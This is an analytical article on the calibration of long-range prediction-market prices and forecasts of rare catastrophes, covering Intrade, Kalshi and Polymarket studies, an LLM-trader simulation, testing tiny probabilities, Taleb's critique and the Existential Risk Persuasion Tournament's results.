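Page and Clemen tested for the bias using about half a million trades in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. They compared each price with how often events at that price happened.

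| Price | All markets | Political markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

The bias was stronger in trades made more than 100 days before settlement than in later ones. Markets on rival candidates in the same race are not independent, so the study grouped the 1,787 markets into 597 competitions and measured the uncertainty by resampling whole competitions.

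Lost interest can explain only part of the gap Page and Clemen found. A 4% bond pays about 2% over 200 days, so at a price of 20 cents, only traders who thought the chance was below 18% would have expected to earn more by betting against the event than by holding the bond. That accounts for about two points of the gap, which was nearly five points across all markets and nine in politics. They think traders may want much more than a bank's rate of interest. A skilled trader who can make 2% on each of five quick trades earns about 10%, and gives that up by leaving the money in one slow contract.

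They conclude that markets on events a year or more away will "either fail to generate a price or the price will be systematically biased". Their data offer little evidence at that range, because the markets lasted 205 days on average and 649 at most.

### Kalshi and Polymarket

The bias persists on newer and much larger exchanges. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (*Makers and Takers*, 2026) found it in more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange. Prices there became more accurate as contracts neared closing. Le (*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, 2026) used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket through the end of 2025 to measure how the bias varies with the subject and the time left.

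Le's formula converts a price p into a corrected probability p*:

ln(p*/(1 − p*)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

The price needs no correction if the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50 cents, so the formula moves them further away from it, while a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. A nonzero intercept moves every probability in the same direction, towards "yes" or "no".

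The slope on Kalshi, averaged over six subjects and four trade sizes, rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 at horizons of more than a month. It differed greatly between subjects and between the two exchanges.

| Market | 2 days to a week | A week to a month | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, Kalshi | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Politics, Polymarket | 2.08 | 1.67 | 1.08 |
| Sports, Kalshi | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
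| Sports, Polymarket | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| Entertainment, Kalshi | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

The slope is higher further from closing even when the questions stay the same. Le checked this with 2,859 Kalshi contracts that people traded at every stage, from more than a month before closing to the last day. For politics, the slope was 1.63 more than a month before closing and 1.34 in the last day. For sports, it was 1.37 and 0.89. Using the same contracts throughout avoids the problem that affected the Metaculus comparisons, where long-running questions could differ from short ones.

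Tied-up money can't be the main reason for the bias in politics. The slope is already 1.83 in the last week before closing, when a 4% bond would pay less than 0.1% over the remaining time. Le suggests that committed supporters on both sides may keep political prices away from the extremes. Tied-up money fits sports better, because the slope there is close to 1 in the last week and higher further from closing. But a few months' interest still looks too small to explain a slope of 1.74.

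A political contract priced at 10 cents on Kalshi, more than a month from closing, implies odds of 1 to 9. The correction raises those odds to the power of 1.73, which gives odds of 0.022, or a probability of about 2%. On this calculation, anyone who read the price as a probability would overstate the chance by a factor of more than four.

That figure uses the slope alone. For political contracts, the intercept's absolute value averaged 0.21 and was about 0.5 at its largest. An intercept of 0.5 in either direction would change the 2% to 1.3% or 3.5%. The effect is bigger in the middle of the scale. A price of 50 cents stays at 50% whatever the slope, but an intercept of 0.5 in either direction changes it to 38% or 62%.

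The choice of exchange matters even more. With Polymarket's slope of 1.08, the same 10-cent price corresponds to a probability of 8.5%. Polymarket's political prices look almost calibrated in the last column of the table, which is the most relevant one for distant events. Le describes the bias in political prices as the most stable result across the two exchanges, but this is true of the average over all horizons.

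As with the pooled Metaculus forecasts, the estimates are less precise than the number of trades suggests, because many trades share one outcome. The Kalshi political data, for example, cover about 850 separate events. When Le allowed for shared outcomes, the margins of error became about 50 times larger, and roughly half of the variation in slopes was noise.

Le's longest category, "over a month", covers everything from five weeks to several years. Half of the medium-sized political trades on Kalshi took place within 62 days of closing, and half of the large ones within nine days. Kalshi's records begin in July 2021, and Le could use only contracts that had settled by the end of 2025, so a contract about 2029 could be included only if it had settled early. Applying a slope of 1.73 to a five-year political price therefore assumes that the bias is the same at five years as at a few months.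 Theory suggests the bias should grow over longer periods, but nobody has measured this.

The formula doesn't cover very small probabilities either. Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so a contract at 2 cents has no estimated correction.

### Does paying interest solve the problem?

Exchanges can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, and by early 2026 they paid 3.25% and 4% respectively. Kalshi's rate lowers the 18-cent threshold to about 4 cents for someone whose alternative is a 4% bond over five years.

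Paying interest only partly solves the problem. The exchanges pay it on a contract's current value, so a trader who buys $500 of contracts and sees the price halve earns interest on only $250. Traders who would otherwise have bought shares may also expect to give up returns of far more than 4% a year. Antweiler proposed that the operator invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns that reflect each trader's attitude to risk. That would help with the second problem.

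Evidence from real markets is scarce. Page and Clemen found the bias on Intrade even though it paid interest, but only balances above $20,000 earned any. Kalshi's interest policy is too recent for a five-year test, since no contract can have run under it for much more than two years by December 2026.

Maresca therefore simulated the problem with language models. In each of 400 markets, ten traders run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received $10,000 apiece and traded one contract for ten rounds. The event's true probability was either 5% or 95%. The traders didn't know the probability, but each saw the results of 200 random draws made with it. One trader, for example, saw 12 successes in 200 and estimated 6.4%. Half the markets settled after four days and half after two years, and half of each group paid interest. Over two years, traders could earn 8% safely on money they kept out of the market, or an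 expected 20% with some risk.

| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market | 75% | 17% | 62% |

The longer horizon added 0.72 percentage points to the average error, and interest removed 0.60 of those points, or 83%. Maresca calls the 0.72 points a bias, but the measure ignores the direction of the errors, so it also counts prices that strayed away from 50 cents.

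The 83% is a rough estimate. Given its p-value of 0.022, the true reduction could plausibly be between 0.1 and 1.1 points. When Maresca averaged the error over all ten rounds instead of using only the final price, the reduction was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The effect on participation is much clearer. Traders took most of their money out of the two-year markets when there was no interest, and put most of it back when there was.

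Maresca concludes that earlier research may have overstated the damage to accuracy. An extended version of Antweiler's model predicted an error of about six points, so that an event with a 5% probability would sell for 11 cents. Maresca also cites biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points from Page and Clemen, but their published gaps at 20 and 80 cents are 4.7 and 7.4 points for all markets, and 9.1 and 12.8 for political ones. The simulation tested events at 5% and 95%, close to the ends of the scale, where Page and Clemen found that prices were nearly right, so the comparison doesn't show that the bias on Intrade was exaggerated.

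Maresca also suggests that real markets have less information about distant events, and that this uncertainty looks like mispricing. But uncertainty alone shouldn't produce the pattern. If traders know little but judge the odds well, they will set fewer extreme prices, and events priced at 20 cents will still happen about 20% of the time. On Intrade, they happened 15% of the time.

Simulated traders may not behave like real ones. The ten traders were the same model, so they disagreed only because their random draws differed and because some were told to accept medium risk and others high risk. Real traders also hold different beliefs about politics and technology. Earlier experiments found that markets of language models follow textbook theory more closely than human markets do, so the simulation probably lacked the gamblers and partisans who may set extreme prices on real exchanges.

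Maresca also removed the most cautious traders after pilot runs because they rarely used the market, but those are the traders a long horizon is most likely to drive away. All the trading took place at the start, and traders then had to wait, whereas real traders can sell at any time and may worry about having to sell at a bad price. The simulation gives good reason to expect that interest will bring more money into long-range markets, but it is much weaker evidence of how accurate a real five-year price will be, especially on a subject where nobody can look at 200 past cases.

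### Reading the price of an AI contract

The cryptocurrency wallet Solflare lists contracts on when OpenAI will achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual work. Its undated listing, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, shows prices of 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. The 2030 contract pays out if OpenAI announces by 31 December 2029 that it has achieved AGI, and OpenAI is also the source for checking the outcome.

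These terms make the contract easy to resolve, but its price is at best the probability that OpenAI will announce AGI. OpenAI might do so when most researchers disagreed, or it might build a system that others would call AGI and avoid the word. If another company built AGI first, that would not count.

Suppose the contract stands at 44 cents with three years left and pays no interest, while a bond pays 4% a year. Page and Clemen's rule implies that anyone who puts the chance between 37% and 49% has no reason to trade. If the exchange pays out as soon as OpenAI makes an announcement, buyers could also have their money within months, while people betting against it must wait until the end of 2029. The longer wait gives those people another reason not to trade, which may push the price up.

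Le's formula helps only a little. With Kalshi's slope for distant political events, 44 cents becomes 40%, and with Polymarket's it stays at about 44%. An intercept of -0.5 or 0.5 would turn the 40% into 29% or 52%. It isn't clear that a political correction applies, since Le estimated no slope for technology and put Polymarket's contracts on technology launches under "Other". The slope matters more for the 15-cent contract, which becomes about 5% with Kalshi's slope and 13% with Polymarket's.

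Heavy trading would not show that a market's prices are well calibrated. Page and Clemen found no significant link between a market's volume and its calibration. Le found that the prices of large political trades on Kalshi were more compressed towards 50 cents than those of small trades, although the evidence for this on Polymarket was weak.

Subtracting one contract's price from another's may also give a biased probability. The prices for 2028 and 2030 differ by 18 cents, which would imply an 18% chance of an announcement in 2028 or 2029 if the biases in the two prices cancelled out. They may not, because the contracts have different horizons and their prices are different distances from 50 cents.

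The 44-cent price is reasonable evidence that traders considered an announcement before 2030 a serious possibility but far from certain. We can't use it to determine whether the chance is nearer 35% or 50%. A sudden change in the price would be easier to interpret. If the contract rose from 44 to 60 cents in a week, the cost of tying up money would have barely changed, so the most likely explanation would be that traders had learned something or changed their minds.

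## Can forecasts of very unlikely events be tested?

Le's correction for market prices doesn't apply below 5 cents, which corresponds to a 5% chance, but many of the dangers people most want forecast, such as nuclear war, may well be less likely than that in any one year. Researchers could test such forecasts by collecting many of them and counting how often the events happen, but they rarely have enough unrelated cases. They can more easily check whether a person's forecasts for 10 and 100 years are consistent, and whether people give the same answer in percentages as in odds.

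### How many cases would it take?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of n unrelated events, and 1% is right. The chance that none of them happens is

0.99ⁿ

which falls to 5% only when n reaches about 300. A researcher who sees no events in 100 cases has little reason to call the forecaster too pessimistic, since that would happen 37% of the time anyway. Forecasts of 0.1% need about 3,000 cases, and forecasts of one in a million need about three million. The US intelligence tournament asked several hundred questions in four years, and its organizers deliberately avoided very unlikely events.

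It takes even more cases to tell two forecasters apart. Suppose one always says 1% and the other always says 0.1%, and 1% is right. These are the scores to expect:

| | Says 1% | Says 0.1% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.00990 | 0.00998 | 0.00008 |
| Log score | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.014 |

The second forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten, but the Brier scores are almost identical. The log score separates the two much more clearly, but luck also affects it more. Over 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster gets the better result on both scores. Over 300 questions, the second forecaster still does better about 20% of the time. A researcher would need about 2,000 questions with the Brier score, or about 1,100 with the log score, for the gap between the forecasters to be twice its standard error.

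The log score is still the better choice for rare events, because it needs fewer questions and gives forecasters more reason to think carefully about small probabilities. Someone who believes 1% but says 0% to save effort adds only 0.0001 to their expected Brier score, so they have almost no reason to think harder. With the log score, they risk an infinite penalty. But one outcome can decide the ranking. A forecaster who gives a one-in-a-million chance to something that happens scores 13.8 on that question. Over 1,000 questions, that adds 0.014 to their average, as much as the whole gap in the table.

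All this assumes that the events are unrelated. A forecaster might answer 300 questions about whether each of 30 cities will have a week-long blackout in each of ten years, with a 1% chance each time. If the cities share a power grid and always fail together, there are only ten independent cases. The chance of seeing no blackout is then 90% instead of 5%. If the grid fails once, 30 of the 300 events happen, and a correct forecast of 1% looks ten times too low. Wars, pandemics and financial crises also tend to affect many places at once.

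For a global catastrophe, there is only one case to observe. Tetlock and colleagues note that nobody will ever know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 25 years.

When a tiny probability comes from a calculation, people can at least examine the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

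P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the risk in those flawed cases is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk. Ord and his co-authors tested their argument on safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The argument doesn't show that the collider was dangerous, because the result depends on the risk if the calculation is flawed, which could also be tiny. But researchers can measure how often published calculations contain mistakes, because mistakes are far more common than disasters.

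### Adding up the risk over many years

Long-range forecasts of rare events also have to be consistent with shorter ones. For example, a 1% yearly risk implies a risk of about 63% over a century if the yearly risk stays constant and the years are independent.

The formula overestimates the risk over a century for someone who is unsure of the yearly risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. Their estimate for next year is 1%, but their estimate for the century is half of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 43%. Each year without the event should make them more confident that the risk is zero, so the years are not independent from their point of view.

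Tetlock and colleagues checked how closely their forecasters followed the formula on nuclear proliferation and borders. They took each person's five-year forecast, calculated the 10- and 25-year forecasts it implied, and compared these with the person's answers. For example, a five-year forecast of 20% implies 36% over 10 years and 67% over 25, so someone who answered 50% and 80% was off by an average of 13.5 points. Across all the questions, the average gap was about 8 points, compared with 10 points for a cruder rule that adds the risks together.

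People raised their forecasts for longer periods, by an average of 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years and another 8 between 10 and 25. But when someone's five-year forecast was 10% or more, their later ones were usually lower than the formula implied. Tetlock and his co-authors suspect that people stayed too close to their first number. They also consider whether the risks themselves changed over time, but doubt that they did between 1997 and 2022. People may also have been uncertain about the yearly risk, in which case a long-range forecast lower than the formula's would be correct.

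Rounding to the nearest 10% also distorted the comparison. A five-year risk of 4% implies a 25-year risk of 18%, but these round to 0% and 20%. The formula converts a five-year risk of 0% into 0% for every horizon, so a consistent person would seem to be off by 20 percentage points.

Tetlock and colleagues say the proliferation experts, the most accurate group, were also the most consistent, but the evidence for this is thin because expertise had no significant effect on the size of the gap (p = .31). A well-established link between accuracy and consistency would be useful because researchers can check consistency without waiting 25 years.

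### The nuclear-war forecasts of 1997

In 1997 Tetlock also asked his 34 participants how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, not counting warning shots, within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table shows the average forecasts of the proliferation experts and of the other participants, and what each group's ten-year figure would imply if the yearly risk were constant.

| Horizon | Experts | Implied by their 10-year figure | Non-experts | Implied by their 10-year figure |
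|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | | 13% | |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' averages fit the formula closely, while the non-experts' rise far too slowly. This doesn't prove that individual non-experts reasoned badly, because they disagreed widely and averaging hides that. If half of them had said 0% for ten years and half 26%, and all had then applied the formula correctly, their average for the century would have been 48%.

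By 2022 the first two horizons had passed without nuclear war. The experts had better Brier scores, 0.02 against 0.07 at 25 years, but anyone who gives a lower probability to an event that doesn't happen gets a better score, whether or not they understood the risk better.

A fairer test compares the probabilities that each group gave to the actual outcome. On average, the experts gave 25 years without nuclear war a probability of 89%, and the non-experts gave it 82%. The ratio is 0.89/0.82, or 1.09. Someone who thought in 1997 that the two forecasts were equally likely to be right should now favour the experts' by 52% to 48%. If both groups had kept giving the same forecasts, it would take about 37 such periods in a row, or more than 900 years without nuclear war, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the experts' favour.

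A single nuclear attack would have been stronger evidence in the other direction, moving the same person to 62% in favour of the non-experts' forecast. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if someone had used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have had a log score of 3.21 and the non-experts 2.63.

The forecasts seem to have depended heavily on people's general beliefs about nuclear deterrence. Those who thought it was fragile gave higher chances of war, and the correlation rose from 0.55 for ten-year forecasts to 0.77 for hundred-year forecasts. If the experts were right about the first 25 years because deterrence is robust, that might be a reason to trust them about the next 75. Doing so would make no practical difference here, because both groups put the chance of nuclear war by 2097 at about 40%.

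### Percentages, odds and lightning

A forecast of a very unlikely event can also depend on how people are asked for it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about human extinction and other disasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It also surveyed the public, asking some people for percentages and others for odds. The second group first saw examples, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn will become US president. Their answers were lower than the first group's, by a margin that surprised the institute's staff.

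The survey changed two things at once. People may have given lower numbers because the examples drew their attention to tiny probabilities, or because they were no longer answering in percentages, which make most people think of a scale from 1 to 100. If the examples caused the drop, researchers can move the answer up or down by choosing different ones. If the switch from percentages caused it, many earlier surveys may have overstated the risks people had in mind.

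Experts who had already thought about extinction, and superforecasters used to working with probabilities, may be less easily swayed than the public, but the tournament didn't test this.

The format also affects how people read others' forecasts. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people find "5%" less alarming than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" less alarming than "5 in 100". Odds therefore seem to make a risk feel larger, yet people in the institute's survey gave smaller numbers when they answered in odds. The guide recommends frequencies for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals, and advises against comparing "1 in x" figures with different denominators.

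People also tend to overestimate small probabilities, and random error may be enough to explain this. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes a model in which people have a sound sense of the odds but make random mistakes in stating them. Someone who believes the chance is 0.1% can understate it by at most 0.1 percentage points but can overstate it by much more. If the true figure is 0.1%, and half of a group says 1% while the other half says 0.01%, everyone is off by a factor of ten, but the group's average is about 0.5%, five times the true figure. For very small probabilities, a median is usually safer than an average.

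People often ignore unlikely events altogether unless a survey asks about them. Morris (2023), writing with the Forecasting Research Institute in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, calls this a "Heisenberg effect", because asking about an event changes how likely it seems. According to Morris, some supporters of strict precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat a 0.000001% risk as if it were 0.001%. Stan Pinsent objects in a comment on the post that people probably err mainly in one direction, by saying 0.001% when they mean something much smaller.

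Some evidence suggests that people can make fine distinctions between small probabilities. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used data from a large geopolitical tournament to test whether precise forecasts are more accurate than rounded ones. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities, such as 2% rather than 5%. Those probabilities are still far larger than one in 100,000 or one in 100 million, so this doesn't show that forecasters can tell those two apart.

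The institute planned to test that ability directly. It would check whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, ask them whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one such as being struck by lightning, and have them forecast events in simulated worlds. Pinsent suggests asking for the order of magnitude first and then a more exact figure. Tetlock and colleagues favour asking whether a nuclear weapon will ever be used in combat, and then by what date the chance reaches 25%, 50% or 75%. That would let people express a small yearly risk without writing a tiny number.

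The institute's later work has addressed parts of this problem. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), 1,147 people gave either the probability that a quantity would fall within a stated range or the value they thought it had a stated chance of exceeding. But the questions were about ordinary quantities, not rare disasters. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and adds that the XPT's figures may be too high or too low.

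By 2026 the institute was testing AI forecasts in Freeciv, the strategy game described earlier. Researchers could also use its simulated world to test forecasts of very unlikely events. An event with a true chance of 0.1% would happen about 100 times in 100,000 games, enough to measure its frequency to within roughly 20%. Such a test would show whether forecasters can tell small probabilities apart in a game, but not whether they know the real chance of a nuclear war.

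### Taleb's objection

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks even a perfect record on such questions would be of little use. He first made this argument with Tetlock in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), which distinguishes yes-or-no events from losses that can be of any size. A few observers before 1914 saw that Europe's great powers might go to war, but Taleb and Tetlock say virtually everyone failed to foresee that the war would kill some 20 million people. Someone who had correctly forecast "war" would still have been unprepared for its scale.

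The mathematics is fairly simple. Let X be the number of deaths in a year's worst war and K a threshold, say one million. The expected deaths from wars above the threshold are

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The first part is the probability multiplied by the threshold of a million deaths, so a 1% probability gives 10,000 deaths a year. The second part depends on how far the death tolls of such wars tend to exceed a million. For many kinds of disaster, the chance of exceeding a large size x is proportional to x^(−α). The smaller the *tail index* α, the more common extreme cases are.

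| Tail index α | Average deaths in a war above one million | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 million | 15,000 |
| 1.5 | 3 million | 30,000 |
| 1.15 | 7.7 million | 77,000 |
| 1 or less | no finite average | no finite average |

Every row has the same correct forecast of 1%. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, adds that probability and expected harm can even move in opposite directions. For example, if big wars become rarer but much deadlier, expected deaths rise.

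Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, say that the tail index for deaths from both pandemics and wars is below 1, which implies an infinite average death toll. The real average must be finite, because deaths can't exceed the world's population. But with an index of 0.8 and a ceiling of eight billion deaths, wars that kill more than one million people would still kill about 26 million on average, and the expected toll would be about 260,000 a year. Taleb and his colleagues call the use of forecasting tournaments for such risks a "masquerade". They prefer *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics that estimates the shape of the tail from the worst cases on record. Dutch engineers use it to decide how high to build dykes.

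In *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), Tetlock and two colleagues replied that his tournaments were never meant to test forecasts of very unlikely events. They say the US tournament was designed to improve intelligence analysts' judgment on questions that would resolve soon. They expect the benefits of training and selecting forecasters to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly.

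They also argue that governments have to judge how likely a catastrophe is before deciding whether to guard against it. People can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, and a government that acted on every such fear would have to ban nearly everything. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, and limit their advice to dangers that can multiply and spread through a whole system, as a pandemic does. That leaves fewer dangers to consider, but a government still has to judge whether a new technology poses one of them.

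Tetlock's side sees the two approaches as complementary. Better forecasters raise fewer false alarms for the same number of correct warnings, and policymakers then decide how many false alarms to accept. In the article's hypothetical example, a government that wants to catch half of all threats would have a false-alarm rate of 16% with superforecasters and 31% with ordinary forecasters. If it wants to catch 99%, the rates are 90% and 96%. A very cautious government would therefore gain much less from better forecasters, which partly supports Taleb.

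In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) rejected the compromise and said the 2013 paper had meant the opposite. They asked for proof that changing a forecast of conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% makes any practical difference. Tetlock and his co-authors had offered a more favourable example, a president whose estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 rose from 1% to 10% after warnings in late 2019. Neither example shows how often better probabilities lead to better decisions.

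Taleb is right that we can't work out the expected loss from a disaster from its probability alone. The expected loss is the probability that losses pass the threshold for a disaster, multiplied by the average loss when they do, so both numbers matter. If a treaty halves the chance of a major war without changing how deadly such wars are, it halves the expected deaths from major wars, however heavy the tail of the distribution.

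Forecasters can also give probabilities for several thresholds. In the XPT, they estimated the chances of disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity and of ones that leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Morris's post, proposed adding thresholds in between, because people who picture 99% of humanity dying may forget that this would leave about 80 million survivors. But disasters that pass a higher threshold are rarer, so testing those forecasts would take even more cases.

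Extreme value theory avoids some of this difficulty, because it uses the sizes of many past disasters to estimate how often to expect much larger ones. One could combine the two methods by asking forecasters for the chance of a war that kills a million people, then using historical data to estimate how much less likely larger wars are. But the historical pattern may be changing. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo warn that faster global travel makes the past gaps between pandemics a poor guide to the present risk.

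## Does short-range accuracy show whose long-range forecasts to trust?

Nobody can score today's forecasts about 2100 for decades, so one option is to trust the people who do best on questions that resolve sooner. This works only if skill at forecasting the next few years carries over to the rest of the century. The best evidence so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which the same people forecast both near-term events and the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100. Over roughly three years, their accuracy was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Instead of waiting for long-range questions to resolve, researchers have also tried rewarding forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, and looking for near-term events that would change people's minds about the long-range risk.

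### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Its own summaries give different counts of superforecasters and experts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams's numbers match the tournament's list of 80 experts, which has 32 people working on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on threats to humanity in general.

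In the first of four stages, participants made forecasts alone. In the second, they discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute mixed the two groups in the third stage, and in the fourth each team read a summary of another team's arguments. The institute paid people for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so an expert who knew something alarming about AI stood to gain by convincing the superforecasters.

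The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. In the last three rows, the experts are specialists in the danger listed.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
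| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Experts and superforecasters were much further apart in percentage points on extinction from AI than on extinction from nuclear war, but the ratios between their estimates were similar. AI experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did, and nuclear experts thought extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. The dispute therefore seems to be partly about AI and partly about how fragile civilisation is.

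The experts were also an unusual sample of their professions. The institute recruited them partly through blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes the risk of extinction seriously. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A random sample of AI researchers might have given a figure lower or higher than 3%.

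### Why months of argument changed so little

Morris reports that the two groups disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions that had divided them most, such as extinction from AI. The institute had expected discussion to bring their views closer.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look harder for evidence for their own view when they face little risk of being proved wrong. They point out that those most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. This fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will change little in the next few years and become dangerous later. The superforecasters didn't change their forecasts much either, and they faced just as little risk of being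 proved wrong about 2100.

Fatigue may have contributed. Some participants said afterwards that the experts and superforecasters met only after months of work, when nothing obliged them to keep posting on the forum. Others missed talking directly instead of exchanging written comments. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander objected that he thought many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute later tested this objection in a smaller study.

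### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, at horizons of up to about three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

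Although the two groups tied overall, the experts were more accurate on AI and the superforecasters on climate technology. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. If the institute had asked more questions about AI and fewer about energy, the experts might have been more accurate overall.

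Both groups did far better than a sample of the public, which was mostly British and American college graduates. The sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Some of this gap probably reflects effort, because the tournament participants spent months on their forecasts, while the public answered a survey.

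Individual participants did not beat either of two simple baselines, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The medians still did not beat the trend baseline, and the evidence that they beat the no-change baseline is weak.

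A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that someone can judge the risk of catastrophes. The no-change rule outperformed the typical participant over three years, but applying it to extinction by 2100 would give a probability of zero.

### Accuracy and worry

The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The risk estimates also showed no consistent pattern across four groups sorted by accuracy.

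A sample this size could have missed a weak relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.15 in either direction to pass the usual 5% test. If the true correlation were 0.1, the study would have had only a one in four chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the true correlation would have to be about 0.21. That requirement rises to 0.28 if only 100 people gave usable answers to both kinds of question, and to nearly 0.5 for the 32 AI experts alone.

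Noise in the accuracy scores makes the test weaker still. Thirty-eight questions give a rough measure of someone's skill, especially when several of them depend on the same trend, such as the pace of AI research. If risk estimates themselves are measured without error, the correlation that researchers can expect to see is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

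If half of the variation in scores is luck, a true correlation of 0.30 between skill and worry would appear as 0.21. If three-quarters is luck, a true correlation of about 0.43 would appear as the same 0.21. The institute's result is therefore good evidence against a strong link between accuracy and worry, but much weaker evidence against a modest one. The participants were also a fairly select group, so their skill varied less, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

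Short-range skill could carry over to long-range forecasts even if accuracy and estimated risk are uncorrelated. Suppose the best estimate of some risk is 2%, and all the skilled forecasters say 2%, while half of the unskilled ones say 0.2% and the other half say 20%. On a logarithmic scale, both groups average 2%, so the correlation is zero, but anyone who listened to the accurate forecasters would get the best estimate. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether accurate forecasters agree with each other more than inaccurate ones do.

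Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over three years, yet their median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 differed by a factor of eight. Whatever the best estimate is, at least one group's median must be too high or too low by a factor of nearly three, despite that group's good short-range scores.

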